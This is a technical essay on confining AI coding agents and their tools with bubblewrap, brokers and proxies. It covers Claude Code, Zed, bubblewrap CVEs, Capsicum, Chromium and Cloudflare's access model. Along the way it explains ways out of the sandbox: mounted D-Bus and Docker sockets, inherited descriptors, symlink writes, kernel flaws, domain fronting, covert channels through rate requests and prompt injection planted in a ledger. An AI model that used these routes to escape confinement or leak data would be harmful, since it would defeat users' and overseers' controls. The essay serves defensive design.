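Anthropic publishes an open-source package, sandbox-runtime, which uses bubblewrap on Linux. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, uses the package to confine shell commands. Claude Code originally asked the user to approve each command that might do harm, but users approved about 93% of the prompts (InfoQ, 2026), so the prompts were a weak check. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing reduced the number of prompts by 84% in internal use. This reduction is a measure of convenience and gives little indication of how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped.

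According to Grida's *Sandbox Runtime (srt)*, an audit of version 0.0.65, a command may read every file except those the policy denies, but may write only where the policy allows. In Claude Code, a sandboxed command can write to the project folder, a temporary folder and any folders the user adds. The sandbox can reach the network only through a proxy outside it, which permits approved domains.

The open reading rule makes the sandbox easy to adopt, since compilers and interpreters read files all over the disk. It also leaves the bookkeeper's SSH key and client B's invoices readable. Anthropic states that Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so users have to name the files themselves. They can also deny the whole home folder and allow the project folder again, as in an example in Anthropic's *Sandboxing*:

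```
{
  "sandbox": {
    "enabled": true,
    "filesystem": {
      "denyRead": ["~/"],
      "allowRead": ["."]
    }
  }
}
```

This brings Claude Code closer to the summariser's command, though system folders stay readable.

Even in a writable project, sandbox-runtime always denies writes to some files that other programs later run or read settings from, including shell start-up files, editor settings and the hooks that Git runs automatically. Otherwise, a sandboxed command could edit one of these files so that its own code runs outside the sandbox later.

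Zed has similar defaults. Its agent's commands can read most of the disk and write to the project, but Git's own data stays read-only even if the user approves writing everywhere else. Each command gets a new, empty `/tmp` unless the user allows unrestricted writing. Commands also cannot open Unix sockets, which programs on the same machine use to communicate.

By default, if bubblewrap is missing or cannot create a sandbox, Claude Code runs commands without one, and Zed may do the same and show a warning with the tool's output. Claude Code's `failIfUnavailable` setting makes it exit instead. Without that setting, a change to the operating system can remove the sandbox while the agent keeps working.

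On macOS, both products use the built-in Seatbelt sandbox. On Windows, both run bubblewrap inside the Windows Subsystem for Linux, although sandbox-runtime also has an early native version that uses a separate user account, firewall rules and restricted process tokens.

Claude Code's documentation still requires bubblewrap, but Anthropic may eventually replace it. *Replace bwrap+socat with vendored srt-launcher on Linux*, by dylan-conway, proposes a single program of about 425 KB to replace bubblewrap and two helper programs. It would use the same sequence of mounts but hide the network helpers from the confined program's process list. One commenter asked why anyone would rewrite a security tool that many people already use and have reviewed. The proposal would remove dependencies that users now install separately, but it would add newer, less tested code to the trusted computing base.

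### Sockets, open files and resource use

A hostile summariser can use anything the host mounted, even if the host's author did not know it was there. A read-only project folder may contain a file of passwords, for example. Anthropic's *Securely deploying AI agents* lists about a dozen common examples, such as `.env` files and private keys, and suggests copying only the needed files into a folder for the job.

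Mounted sockets are more dangerous, because the program on the other end acts with its own permissions. According to bubblewrap's documentation, a sandboxed program that can reach the socket of D-Bus, a message system for Linux desktops, can use it to run commands outside the sandbox. The control socket of Docker, which manages containers, gives access to the whole machine. Mounting a socket read-only does not stop a program from connecting to it and sending requests. A separate network namespace does not block these sockets either, because programs find them by file path. Sandbox-runtime can block them with a system-call filter, but that filter is optional in Claude Code on Linux.

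The summariser also inherits files that the host has already opened. NewReleases' *github containers/bubblewrap v0.11.1* notes that standard input, output and error pass into the sandbox. Any other descriptor the host left open also passes in, unless it was marked to close when a new program starts. If client B's ledger was left open this way, the summariser can read it even though the file does not appear in its view. The host should close all descriptors except those intended for the sandbox.

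Bubblewrap does little to limit resource use. It can cap the size of a temporary file system, as the command does for `/tmp`, but it has no option to limit processor time, total memory or the number of processes. The kernel sets such limits through control groups, which the host has to configure separately, because bubblewrap's `--unshare-cgroup` option only changes what the program can see of its control groups. On a system that uses systemd, for example, the host can start `bwrap` through `systemd-run` with properties such as `MemoryMax` and `TasksMax`. In an example for Docker, Anthropic limits an agent's container to 2 GB of memory, two processors and 100 processes. These limits do not cover disk space, so the summariser could still fill the disk through `/out` unless the host sets a quota.

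### One kernel for the sandbox and the host

Programs inside and outside the sandbox use the same kernel. When the summariser makes a system call, the kernel runs the request with full control of the machine. A bug in the kernel can give a hostile program the same control, and no arrangement of mounts can then restrict it.

Version 0.11.0 of bubblewrap has about 4,500 lines of C, few enough for a reviewer to read. But the kernel enforces the boundary while the tool runs, and the kernel is too large to meet Anderson's requirement that a checking mechanism be small enough to analyse. Unlike a WebAssembly module, a native program can also try hundreds of system calls directly.

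User namespaces make the problem worse because they let ordinary users run kernel code that only administrators could use before, such as the code that mounts file systems and configures networks. Bubblewrap's documentation cites a 2016 flaw, exposed by user namespaces, that let a local user take over the machine. Ubuntu has restricted ordinary programs' use of user namespaces since version 23.10, so a user may have to install a profile that exempts bubblewrap. A distribution that disables user namespaces altogether keeps ordinary users away from this kernel code, but also prevents them from using bubblewrap without administrator rights.

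The summariser's command reduces the exposure with `--disable-userns` and a system-call filter. The flag keeps the summariser from creating a user namespace after it starts, so it cannot regain these powers inside the sandbox. The filter can block system calls that an invoice tool never needs. Docker's default filter blocks about 44, according to Anthropic, and a filter for one program can block far more. Each blocked call leaves an attacker less kernel code to exploit, but the filter has to allow calls for file and memory operations.

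Anthropic writes that a kernel flaw could "theoretically" allow an escape. That understates the risk from a hostile tool, given past attacks through user namespaces. Anthropic recommends a stronger boundary for untrusted code that needs isolation from the host's kernel. One choice is gVisor, which handles most system calls in a separate program before they reach the real kernel. Simple system calls then take about twice as long, and opening and closing many files can be 10 to 200 times slower. Another choice is a virtual machine, which runs its own kernel. Firecracker, a minimal virtual-machine program, can start one in under 125 milliseconds with less than 5 MiB of extra memory. The bookkeeper's summariser opens only a few dozen files, so it would run fast enough in either, though both take more work to set up.

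### Published faults

Several of bubblewrap's past flaws affected only copies installed as setuid programs. Administrators used to install it this way on systems without user namespaces, and it then ran part of its setup with root privileges. In *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163*, McVittie (2026) describes one such flaw, which let a local user misuse those privileges, and names two older ones from 2016 and 2020. Zed refuses to run a setuid copy, partly because text from a model can influence bubblewrap's arguments. Version 0.12.0, released in August 2026, removed setuid support, according to NewReleases' *github containers/bubblewrap v0.12.0*.

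The same release fixed a flaw in ordinary installations of every earlier version. McVittie (2026) explains in *bubblewrap 0.12.0 fixes writes outside sandbox* that bubblewrap, while setting up a sandbox, could follow a symbolic link in untrusted files and create a file or folder outside the sandbox. A program already running in a sandbox could not exploit the flaw, and bubblewrap created the files with the user's permissions, generally not an administrator's. The flaw matters for agents because a host often builds a sandbox around files that a stranger supplied or an earlier tool call wrote. The fix uses `openat2` with a flag that treats the new root as the top of the file system, so even an absolute link resolves inside that root. Debian has fixed its current stable release but lists the previous one, bookworm, as still vulnerable.

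Some products that use bubblewrap have applied it incorrectly. GitLab's *CVE-2025-66479* (2025) describes a version of sandbox-runtime that did not enforce its network limits when the policy allowed no domains, so the strictest setting left the network open. SecurityWeek quotes a researcher who complained that Anthropic had assigned the advisory to the library and not to Claude Code, so teams that depended on the sandbox were not told that it was effectively off.

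Another fault arises because a mount can protect a file inside a writable folder only if the file exists when the sandbox starts. GitLab's *CVE-2026-25725* (2026) describes a Claude Code settings file that was left unprotected when it was missing. Code in the sandbox could create the file, and Claude Code would act on it with the user's full permissions at the next start. Sandbox-runtime now puts an empty read-only file at such a path while a command runs. If something kills the session before cleanup, the placeholder remains and can stop Claude Code from saving its settings. Zed similarly warns that if a project has no Git data when the sandbox starts, a command can create some, and Git may later run programs named in it.

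The part of the product that runs outside the sandbox can also break the boundary by using files from inside without checking them. In GitLab's *CVE-2026-39861* (2026), a sandboxed command could leave a symbolic link in the project, and Claude Code, running outside the sandbox, would later write through it to another part of the disk. Neither program could have made that change alone without the user's approval. GitLab lists the severity as 10 out of 10. The invoice host could make the same mistake when it collects the report. If `/out/report.txt` is a link to client B's ledger, the link doesn't resolve inside the sandbox, but a host that opens it with the bookkeeper's permissions will open the real ledger. The host should refuse links when it reads from `/out`.

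Anthropic fixed all three faults in its products. The faults were in the policy or in the host's handling of files, where bubblewrap leaves the decisions to its caller, and none broke the kernel's separation of namespaces. Such mistakes are probably a more common danger than kernel bugs when a tool is misdirected or faulty, but someone writing a hostile tool can look for both.

### Running native programs unchanged

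Bubblewrap's main advantage over WebAssembly is that it can run existing programs without porting them. To run the summariser as a WebAssembly module, a developer has to compile its PDF library to WebAssembly and replace any feature that the host's interface doesn't support. In bubblewrap, the summariser can load native libraries, start a command-line converter and run Python scripts.

The Rust compiler from the previous section can run this way too. The host binds the compiler, the source code and the downloaded libraries as read-only, and adds one writable folder for the result. If the source uses `include_str` to insert a file, the compiler can find only files in those folders, which don't contain the SSH key. Build scripts, which are native programs that run during compilation, have the same limits.

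Finding out what a program needs can take trial and error. When a file is missing from the view, the program may report a confusing error or silently use a default. Grida notes that macOS records refused operations in its system log, while on Linux a developer needs a tracing tool such as `strace` to see them.

Some programs do not work in the sandbox. Web browsers may be unable to confine their own helper processes if bubblewrap's caller has blocked the necessary system calls or left out the files containing the browser's confinement rules. Anthropic lists Docker and the file-watching program watchman as incompatible with its sandbox. Bubblewrap may also fail inside an unprivileged container, because it cannot mount a new `/proc` there. Claude Code has a weaker mode that reuses the container's `/proc`, which lets the sandboxed command see information about other processes in the container.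 Users can also exempt a command such as `docker compose` from the sandbox, but it then runs with all their permissions. If the agent can edit the file that tells `docker compose` what to start, it can use the exempted command to act outside the sandbox.

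## Brokers: keeping the resource outside the tool's reach

In the bubblewrap example, the host fetched the exchange rates in advance and mounted them as a file, because the summariser had no network access. That works only if the required rates are known in advance. Suppose one of client A's invoices is in Norwegian kroner and dates from last November. The summariser reads the currency and date only after the job has started. To supply the rate then, the host can run a broker, a separate program that keeps the token and the network connection and looks up rates on request. If the summariser had the token and network access itself, a hostile one could send the token and the invoices to anyone.

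### Performing the operation or passing a handle

A broker can perform an operation itself and return only the result, such as an exchange rate. It can also open a resource and pass the tool a narrow handle to it. On Linux the handle is usually a file descriptor, which the broker sends over a Unix socket. If the broker opens `march/0412.pdf` and sends the descriptor to the summariser, the kernel adds an entry for the same open file to the summariser's descriptor table. The summariser can then read that invoice even if no path in its sandbox leads to it.

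| | The broker performs the operation | The broker passes a descriptor |
|---|---|---|
| **Revocation** | It refuses the next request | The tool keeps access until it closes the descriptor or exits |
| **Speed** | Each operation needs a message | The tool reads and writes at full speed after one message |
| **Auditing** | It can record every operation | It can record only that it opened the file |
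| **What the tool can do afterwards** | Use the data it has received | Read the rest of the file, or pass the descriptor to another process |

Revoking access is hard because the tool has its own descriptor for the file. The Linux man-pages' *unix(7)* (2026) describes the transfer as equivalent to duplicating the descriptor into the other process, so the broker cannot end the summariser's access by closing its own copy.

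Watson, Anderson and colleagues (2010), in *Capsicum*, measured the speed of this method by moving gzip's compression code into a sandboxed process and passing it one descriptor for the input and one for the output. The sandbox added about 2.4 milliseconds to each run, regardless of file size. For files of around 512 KB, the total time was within 5% of gzip's time without the sandbox. If gzip had sent the file's contents in messages, the overhead would have grown with the size of the file.

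A descriptor can also allow more than its sender intended. On ordinary Unix systems, a program with a read-only descriptor can still change the file's metadata, such as its access permissions. Capsicum therefore gives each descriptor a set of permitted operations, chosen from about 60. Linux descriptors have no such set, so a host has to block unwanted calls with a system-call filter.

A descriptor works well for the bookkeeper's invoices, since the summariser needs the whole file anyway. It also suits the report, because if the host creates the report file and passes a descriptor for writing to it, the host never has to open a name that the summariser left behind, which could be a link to client B's ledger. But the exchange-rate service requires the token in every request. A program that writes its own requests would need to have the token, so the broker has to send the requests itself.

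### Ostia, Capsicum and Casper

Researchers turned to brokers partly because checking system calls from outside had worked badly. In many early sandboxes for Unix programs, a monitor examined each call and told the kernel to allow or refuse it. The kernel then looked up the file name again, which left a race in which the name could come to refer to a different file after the check.

Garfinkel, Pfaff and Rosenblum had built such a monitor, and in *Ostia* (2004) they replaced it with a broker. A small kernel module blocks every call that reaches a file or network address by name. A library inside the sandbox turns the blocked call into a message to the broker, which checks the request against its policy. If the request is to open a file and the policy allows it, the broker opens the file and returns the descriptor. Renaming a file or creating a folder yields no descriptor, so the broker performs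 the operation and returns a result code. Reads and writes on open descriptors go straight to the kernel with no added overhead.

The broker opens the same file it checked, provided it uses the system's race-free methods. Garfinkel and colleagues warn that a broker that opens files naively has the same races as any carelessly written program. But developers have to get this right only in the broker, whereas the older monitor depended on how each sandboxed program made its calls. The new kernel module was also smaller, with 200 lines of C instead of 1,400. The library added 1,000 lines, but it runs alongside the untrusted program, so it is outside the trusted computing base.

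Capsicum built a similar restriction into the kernel of FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system. Once a program enters capability mode, it can no longer reach files by path, contact network addresses or signal other processes by number. It can use only the descriptors it holds, and it cannot leave the mode. Watson and colleagues put tcpdump, a program that displays network traffic, into this mode with a two-line change, but it then failed to look up host names. The library code for lookups opens a configuration file and contacts a server only on first use, and by then tcpdump had already lost the access it needed.

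FreeBSD's developers addressed such problems with a broker, Casper. FreeBSD's *casperd(8)* (2013) describes a DNS service that resolves names for sandboxed programs from a separate process outside the sandbox. The current manual page, *libcasper(3)*, lists eight services, including one for opening files that the user named on the command line. A program's connection to a service is a capability, and the program can narrow it by setting limits. FreeBSD added a general network service only in August 2020, according to its change log. The main practical drawback of brokers is that somebody has to write a service for each kind of operation that sandboxed programs need.

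### Chromium and the desktop portals

Chromium, the open-source browser underlying Google Chrome, uses brokers on a much larger scale. Chromium's *Sandbox* describes the Windows version, in which a broker supervises sandboxed processes. The developers assume that a sandboxed process is running malicious code from about the moment it accepts outside input. Windows denies these processes access to nearly everything. A library in each process forwards certain blocked calls to the broker, which can make the call itself, change its parameters or refuse it.

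The library also checks the policy before it sends a request, to avoid pointless messages. Chromium treats this check as a speed optimisation, not a security guarantee, because malicious code can skip it. An agent host can likewise check inside the tool, so that a well-behaved tool gets an error quickly, and have the broker repeat the check on every request it receives.

On Linux, Chromium uses both forms of brokering. In the mailing-list thread *How does chromium renderer access filesystem on linux?* (Jiang, 2023), Matt Denton explains that the processes that draw web pages never open files themselves. The browser sends them file descriptors over a Unix socket, because the kernel's system-call filter cannot check file paths. Other processes run third-party libraries, some of which the developers cannot edit. Chromium gives each of these processes its own broker and turns the libraries' `open`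 calls into requests to that broker.

The source code of that broker, *broker_host.cc*, shows why a broker has to interpret names carefully. On Linux, the path `/proc/self` leads to information about whichever process looks it up. If the broker opened such a path as written, it would give the sandboxed process information about itself, so it replaces `self` with the sandboxed process's ID. The broker also checks a path before opening the file by that path, which could allow a race if a hostile process swapped in a symbolic link between the two steps. None of the commands the broker accepts creates a link, so the sandboxed process has little opportunity to do this.

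Desktop applications packaged with Flatpak run under bubblewrap and reach outside resources through brokers called portals. Snapcraft's *XDG Desktop Portals* says that portals began in Flatpak and are now a common Linux desktop standard. When an application asks the file chooser portal for a file, a dialog opens outside the sandbox. The user's selection both identifies the file and gives the application access to it, so the broker doesn't have to judge a path supplied by the application.

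For the bookkeeper, this is better than a prompt to let a tool open a path the model suggested. A misled model could open the dialog but could not choose the folder. The application can still mislead the bookkeeper, though, because Flatpak's *File Chooser* lets it set the dialog's title and the label on the accept button.

Flatpak's *Document portal* gives applications revocable access to selected files through a special file system, where each application sees only the files it may use. Reading, writing, deleting and granting access to others each have a separate permission, which a later call can revoke. The application uses ordinary paths, but the portal stays between it and the real file. To add a file, a caller must send an open file descriptor to prove that it already has access. This prevents a confused-deputy attack in which a caller names a file it cannot access and tricks the portal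 into exporting it.

### One brokered request for an exchange rate

Before starting bubblewrap, the host creates a pair of connected Unix sockets. It gives one end to the broker and leaves the other open for the summariser to inherit. The connection works in a sandbox with no network, because it already exists and never leaves the machine. The broker records that the connection belongs to job 17.

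When the summariser finds the invoice in kroner, it sends the name of an operation, two currency codes and a date. In simplified form, the broker then does the following:

```
# Broker: a separate process outside the summariser's sandbox
function handle(connection, request):
    job = jobs[connection]                   # recorded when the tool started
    if request.operation != "rate":          refuse
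    if request.from not in job.currencies:   refuse
    if request.to   not in job.currencies:   refuse
    if request.date not in job.period:       refuse
    if job.requests_left == 0:               refuse
    job.requests_left = job.requests_left - 1

    url = rate_url(request)                  # always starts at rates.example
    repeat up to 4 times:
        if origin(url) not in job.origins:   refuse
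        address = look_up(host(url))
        if is_private(address):              refuse
        headers = {}
        if origin(url) == "https://rates.example":
            headers.authorization = token
        reply = send(url, address, headers)  # connect to the address just checked
        log(job, request, url, reply.status)
        if not is_redirect(reply):
            return rate_in(reply)            # one number, or an error
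        url = absolute(reply.location, url)
    refuse
```

The broker builds the web address from values it has checked, and the summariser never supplies one, so text in an invoice cannot send the request elsewhere.

The service may reply with a redirect, which tells the client to try another address. Many web libraries follow redirects automatically, so the broker's author has to turn this off and handle each redirect in the loop. Grida requires the host to authorise every redirect again before sending anything. If a redirect leads to a different origin, meaning a different scheme, host or port, the host must also remove the credentials unless a separate grant covers the new origin. Otherwise, a bad redirect from the exchange-rate service could send the token to another company.

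The broker looks up the host name once, refuses private addresses and connects to the address it checked, since a second lookup could return a different one. This does not work on networks where all traffic goes through a company proxy that does its own lookups, because the broker cannot see which address the proxy chose. Grida says the host must then either reject the route or stop claiming that it blocks private addresses.

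Finally, the broker returns only one number, not the service's full reply. Some web services repeat the request's headers in their error messages, so a broker that forwarded every reply unchanged could leak the token to the summariser.

### Using a token without holding it

Because the token stays in the broker's memory, the summariser cannot copy it into a report or use it from another machine. When the broker closes the connection, the summariser's access ends. But while the connection is open, the summariser can make the broker use the token, even for purposes other than summarising.

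The `rate` operation allows little misuse. A hostile summariser could use up the bookkeeper's paid requests, up to the job's limit. It could also send information to the exchange-rate service by choosing which rates to request. If the broker accepts 30 currencies and any date in one year, there are 30 × 29 × 365 = 317,550 different requests, so each can carry about 18 bits. An international bank account number has at most 34 letters and digits, or about 176 bits, so ten requests could transmit one. Only the service, or someone who can read its logs, would receive the number. The bookkeeper could nearly close this channel with a request that takes no arguments and returns every rate for the period.

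The risk is much greater when the tool writes the request and the broker only adds the token, because the tool can then do whatever the account can do. If the token belongs to a code-hosting site, for example, a hostile tool might copy private code into a public project on the same site. The broker would allow the request because the destination is on its list and the token is valid. Anthropic gives a similar warning about credentials with broad permissions for allowed domains. Hiding a token prevents its theft, but the broker's operations or the service that issued the token must limit how it is used.

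### Network proxies in Anthropic's tools

Anthropic's sandbox-runtime brokers network access through proxies. On Linux, it gives a command a network namespace with no outside connection and runs the proxies on the host, according to Grida's audit. Unix sockets connect the namespace to the proxies. One proxy handles web traffic, and the other handles other kinds of connection. Anthropic's deployment guide describes the same arrangement for a container that has no network and reaches its proxy through a mounted socket, and for a virtual machine that uses a virtual socket.

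Encryption limits what such a proxy can check. For a secure web connection, the program sends the proxy a host name, and the proxy opens a tunnel to that host. Everything sent through the tunnel is encrypted between the program and the website. By default, sandbox-runtime compares the host name with a list of permitted domains, but it cannot read the request, add a token to it, or confirm that it is for the host the program named. On some shared hosting networks, a program can get data past the list by naming a permitted site to the proxy and a different one inside the encrypted request, a technique called domain fronting.

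Anthropic describes three ways to add credentials despite this. Claude Code can be set to send requests for Anthropic's own models unencrypted to a local proxy, which adds the key and forwards them. For other services, a developer can write a custom tool. A Git tool, for example, could pass commands to a proxy on the host, which adds the password and contacts the remote repository. The third option is a proxy that decrypts all traffic, adds the credentials and encrypts it again. The developer has to install the proxy's certificate in the sandbox so that programs there accept it.

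The custom tool is closest to the `rate` operation, since it offers a fixed set of commands and doesn't require intercepting encrypted traffic. The decrypting proxy works with many existing programs, but it can read every password and document that passes through it, so it becomes part of the trusted computing base.

The proxies that filter domains ship as part of a package. Anthropic recommends using a proxy to add credentials to requests to arbitrary services, but users have to assemble that proxy from other software, such as Envoy or mitmproxy.

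### OpenClaw's cloud workers

OpenClaw's cloud workers may call only a fixed list of the Gateway's functions, and they reach the language model through the Gateway too. The Gateway also keeps the full record of the conversation and gives the worker only a limited part for each turn, so an attacker who takes over the worker's temporary machine finds less of the user's history there.

The Gateway stores only hashes of the workers' short-lived credentials, so someone who copied its storage could not easily recover a working credential. Someone who stole a credential from a worker could still use it until it expired, but only to call functions on the permitted list.

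OpenClaw documents the workers as a product feature, but a user has to configure them. By default, sandboxing is off and commands run on the Gateway's machine without prompts. If a user explicitly selects a sandbox without having configured one, OpenClaw fails closed.

### Cloudflare's Agent Access Model

Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, published by Cloudflare, a network and security company, proposes a more ambitious design. It is a reference architecture, not a product, and treats each task as a separate identity. When a task starts, the system combines an approved template with the permissions of the person and the agent service behind it. This sets a limit on the task's permissions that nobody can raise while it runs.

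The task receives a short-lived credential that works only with a secret key, which the host holds and the model never receives. DPoP, the existing internet standard for this, proves that the key's holder sent a request with a given method and address. The proof does not cover the request's body or query parameters, so a host could approve one payment and send another with a valid proof. The proposal therefore requires the host to finalise the complete request, authorise it and then send exactly that request.

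Both the host and the network enforce the task's limits. The host can check what a call does, such as whether it reads or updates a record. The network layer can often check only the destination, but it also covers programs that the agent started. Silverlock aims for the two to fail independently where possible, although they share one policy.

The most unusual part is the Trust Ratchet, a rule that removes permissions once a task has handled protected data. In the main example, an agent compares a payment company's report with two ledgers and posts a summary to a finance channel. When the report arrives, the host removes the agent's access to the payment company and its support service, and releases the report to the agent only after every enforcement point has confirmed the change. Later the agent reads a ledger entry containing a planted instruction to attach the account history to a support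 case. The original grant allowed support cases, but the host has since removed that permission, so it refuses the request.

The agent can still post its summary, because that operation is narrow. It accepts a reference to a stored result and posts that result to a fixed destination. The result contains only a status and numeric totals, with no field for free text.

This addresses leaks made up of permitted steps, which a broker can miss when it judges each request separately. But the rule can block legitimate work. If reading the first invoice removed all outside access, the summariser could not look up the rate for kroner. The host would have to fetch every likely rate beforehand or exempt the `rate` operation. Silverlock accepts that broad rules will deny some harmless actions, and suggests using those refusals to improve the template for later tasks.

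Some components already exist, including DPoP and a standard for exchanging a broad credential for a narrower one. An implementer would still have to build the required Trust Ratchet and shared enforcement.

### When a broker is safer than an in-process check

A broker is safer than a check in the tool's own process if the tool cannot reach the resource any other way, the broker can identify the tool making each request, and each request is narrow enough to judge. Running the broker in a separate process does not by itself ensure these conditions.

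If the host runs a broker but leaves the summariser an ordinary network connection, the summariser can contact any server directly, much as a plugin can bypass the dispatcher. Proxies often have a milder form of this problem. Hosts usually specify a proxy through environment variables, which some programs ignore. Anthropic notes that the `fetch` function in Node.js ignores them by default. In a sandbox without a network, such a program fails to connect, but otherwise it bypasses the proxy, even though nobody intended harm. The token also has to be absent from every file the tool can read, or the tool can use it over any connection it has.

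The broker must also identify its callers if it serves more than one. It can't rely on a name in the request, since a hostile tool can write any name. With a Unix socket, the broker can get the connecting program's process number, user and group from the kernel rather than from the program itself. But the summarisers for both clients run as the bookkeeper, so they have the same user, and the kernel can reuse a process number after its process exits. Giving each job a separate connection solves this, because the broker can then tell callers apart by connection.

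A shared broker can apply the wrong permissions even when isolation is correct. Grida found that version 0.0.65 of sandbox-runtime keeps one network policy per manager process. If a host starts two commands with different permitted domains through the same manager, the proxies apply one list to both. The host therefore has to run a separate manager for each set of permissions.

A broker may also need to know which person a request is for. Silverlock describes a shared agent that answers Alice using data only she may see, then reuses the stored answer for Bob. According to Silverlock, no widely deployed system is known to prevent this end to end. For the bookkeeper, a broker that caches invoice summaries should keep a separate cache for each client.

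The last condition is the hardest to meet. Suppose the exchange-rate broker offered `fetch(url)` instead of `rate`. The summariser would still be confined, and the broker could still identify the caller. But a hostile summariser could put the text of an invoice into a URL on the tool author's server and use the broker to fetch it. The request would be well formed and come from the right tool, so the broker would have no rule for refusing it. The log may reveal the leak afterwards, but the broker would in effect have restored the open network access that the sandbox removed. Since the broker runs outside the sandbox, the summariser could also use it to fetch pages from private services on the laptop or the office network.

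A list of permitted origins makes `fetch` much safer. Grida classes the restricted `fetch` as a bounded operation if the host normalizes the URL and checks every redirect against an existing grant. The tool still controls the rest of the URL, and the request body if the broker accepts one. The list is therefore an acceptable limit for a site that only publishes documents, but a poor one for a site where anyone can open an account and read what others upload.

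Narrow operations also take work to write, and they suit some agents better than others. An invoice tool needs one number at a time, but a coding agent may have to download libraries from several sites and run programs that make their own connections. Its broker will probably have to accept some requests that it cannot fully check. The broker still keeps the token secret and records each connection, but it cannot guarantee that no data leaks.

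A broker's advantage over an in-process check therefore depends on the threat. A broker that meets all three conditions can contain a hostile plugin, but an in-process check cannot, because a plugin that shares the host's process always has another route to the resource. If no tool is hostile and only the model is misled, the advantage is much smaller, because a dispatcher can already stop the call. The broker then mainly adds protection against bugs in the tools.

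### Brokers and WebAssembly host functions

IronClaw's `http-request` function does much of what the exchange-rate broker does, but it runs in the same process as the WebAssembly module.

Using a separate broker instead of a host function matters when a bug lets the module read or corrupt the memory of the process it runs in. The attacker then has access to everything that process holds, which may include tokens for other tools, the recorded grants and files open for another client. A broker doesn't protect against policy mistakes. If the list of permitted addresses is wrong, it will send the same bad request as a host function.

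Chromium once tried a design of this kind. In an early Linux sandbox described by Watson and colleagues, a restricted thread ran untrusted code, and a trusted thread in the same address space made system calls for it. The sandbox needed over a thousand lines of hand-written assembly, which the researchers considered risky because any bug would probably create a vulnerability. Chromium's current Linux sandbox uses separate brokers that do not share an address space with the code they serve.

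With a separate broker, a module that escapes from the runtime still won't find the exchange-rate token in memory. It can send requests to the broker, but it could already do that before it escaped. To get the token, the attacker also needs a bug in the broker's request handling, and a short broker with four input fields has few places for one.

The broker needs to be confined too. If it runs with all the bookkeeper's permissions, an attacker who takes it over can read the SSH key. The host can start it in its own bubblewrap sandbox, with a network connection and the token but no home folder. According to a comment in Chromium's source code, the developers keep control over which system calls Chromium's broker makes so that they can loosely sandbox it too.

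Using a separate process adds some delay. Watson and colleagues found that, on 2010 hardware, exchanging a message with a new process added about 40 microseconds to the time needed to create it. This could matter for a function that a module calls millions of times, such as one that reads single bytes, but it is negligible for a web request that takes tens of milliseconds. A host can therefore keep IronClaw's interface unchanged, have `http-request` forward each call to the broker, and store the token only in the broker.

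## Which parts of an agent the boundary covers

A sandbox confines only the programs that the host starts inside it. A bookkeeper's agent might run its invoice summariser in bubblewrap, with a broker for exchange rates. It might also start a third-party calendar server with all the bookkeeper's permissions. If that server were hostile, it could read the bookkeeper's SSH key, however carefully the host had confined the summariser. The host's author must therefore decide which code each sandbox surrounds and how long the sandbox lasts.

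### Three placements

A host can create a new sandbox for every tool call and discard it when the call returns. IronClaw does this for its WebAssembly tools. It validates and compiles each tool once, at registration, then creates a fresh instance for each execution. Each sandbox needs only the permissions for one call, so a call about client A's invoices never has access to client B's.

This placement does not suit a tool that has to keep something open between calls. IronClaw's WebAssembly tools cannot hold a connection in the background, so its *Tool System* developer guide for version 0.24.0 recommends a separate tool server for jobs that need a background connection.

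A host can instead sandbox one command or tool server, and every program it starts, for as long as it runs. This is nearly the same as a sandbox per call for a command that finishes in a second, but a server that runs all day needs permission for every job it might receive in that time.

The largest sandbox surrounds the whole agent, including the host, the agent loop and all the tools. Anything the agent starts on that machine starts inside the sandbox, so the host's author cannot forget to confine a tool. But the host's conversation history is inside too, and so are its credentials unless a broker keeps them elsewhere. The sandbox also doesn't separate the tools from one another.

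Splitting an agent into more processes helps only if the new processes have fewer permissions. Pirch and colleagues make this point about Nanobot, a small agent that has a core loop of under 6,000 lines of code and leaves most functions to its tools. If those tools keep the core's permissions, the design only moves complexity from the core to the tools.

### Two tools in one sandbox

Suppose the bookkeeper's agent has an invoice reader and a page fetcher. The reader can open client A's invoices but has no network access, and the fetcher can contact any website but has no access to files. If they run in separate sandboxes, neither tool can leak the invoices by itself, even if it is malicious.

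If the host runs both tools in one sandbox, that sandbox has to allow both file access and network access. Either tool can then read the invoices and upload them, although the bookkeeper never granted both permissions to one tool. In general, a sandbox shared by tools with grants G₁ to Gₙ must allow the union G₁ ∪ … ∪ Gₙ, and every tool's code can use all of it. A dispatcher may still refuse a call asking the reader to fetch a web page, but a hostile reader can open a network connection itself.

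The number of dangerous combinations grows quickly as an agent gains tools. An agent with four tools that read private data and three that can send data out has 4 × 3 = 12 pairs that could leak data. If all the tools share a sandbox, a single hostile tool can use all 12 pairs.

Separate sandboxes stop hostile code from combining two grants, but the model can still combine them. The reader's output goes into the conversation, and a misled model can copy an invoice into the address of the next page it fetches. Preventing this requires a measure like the one Pirch and colleagues suggest, which gives each call its own context, with only the data it needs and explicit inputs and outputs.

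### Grida's rule for choosing a placement

Sandboxing every operation would be wasteful, and some operations would gain little from it. Under Grida's rule, the host's author decides whether to sandbox an operation by asking first who picks the inputs that carry authority, such as a path, web address or program name, and then how completely the operation limits its own effects.

| Operation | Who picks the inputs that carry authority | What limits the effects | Placement |
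|---|---|---|---|
| Sending the conversation to the model's provider | The host, or the user who approved the provider | One fixed operation at one address | In the host |
| Reading an invoice | The model picks a file name | The host's code reads one file from a granted folder | In the host, with checks on each call |
| Running a shell command | The model picks the program and its arguments | Nothing in the operation itself | A sandbox for that command and everything it starts |
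| Running a third-party plugin | The plugin's author | Nothing the host can rely on | A sandbox for that plugin |

The call to the model provider belongs outside the tools' sandboxes because it needs different network access. If the host and its shell commands shared one list of permitted addresses, the provider's address would have to be on it, and every command could contact the provider too. Grida therefore requires that the host can still reach the model after the user removes every destination from the shell's grant. A custom provider address needs the user's approval, and Grida does not accept an address in a settings file as approval if untrusted content could have influenced that file.

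The invoice reader can run in the host because the model supplies only a file name. A host that serves both clients may still give the reader a folder handle or its own sandbox, in case the host's check has a bug.

A shell command can run any program the model chooses, so checking its arguments does not limit its effects. The host has to set the limits before the command starts. Grida's list covers files, network destinations, child processes, running time, output size and credentials. When the host starts another company's coding agent as a tool, it likewise has to sandbox the whole agent from the start, because the agent picks its own commands. Confining only those commands would leave the agent's own code unrestricted.

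A plugin's code can run before anyone calls its tools, so it needs a sandbox even if each tool it offers looks harmless. Grida treats a plugin tool that accepts arbitrary shell commands as a shell.

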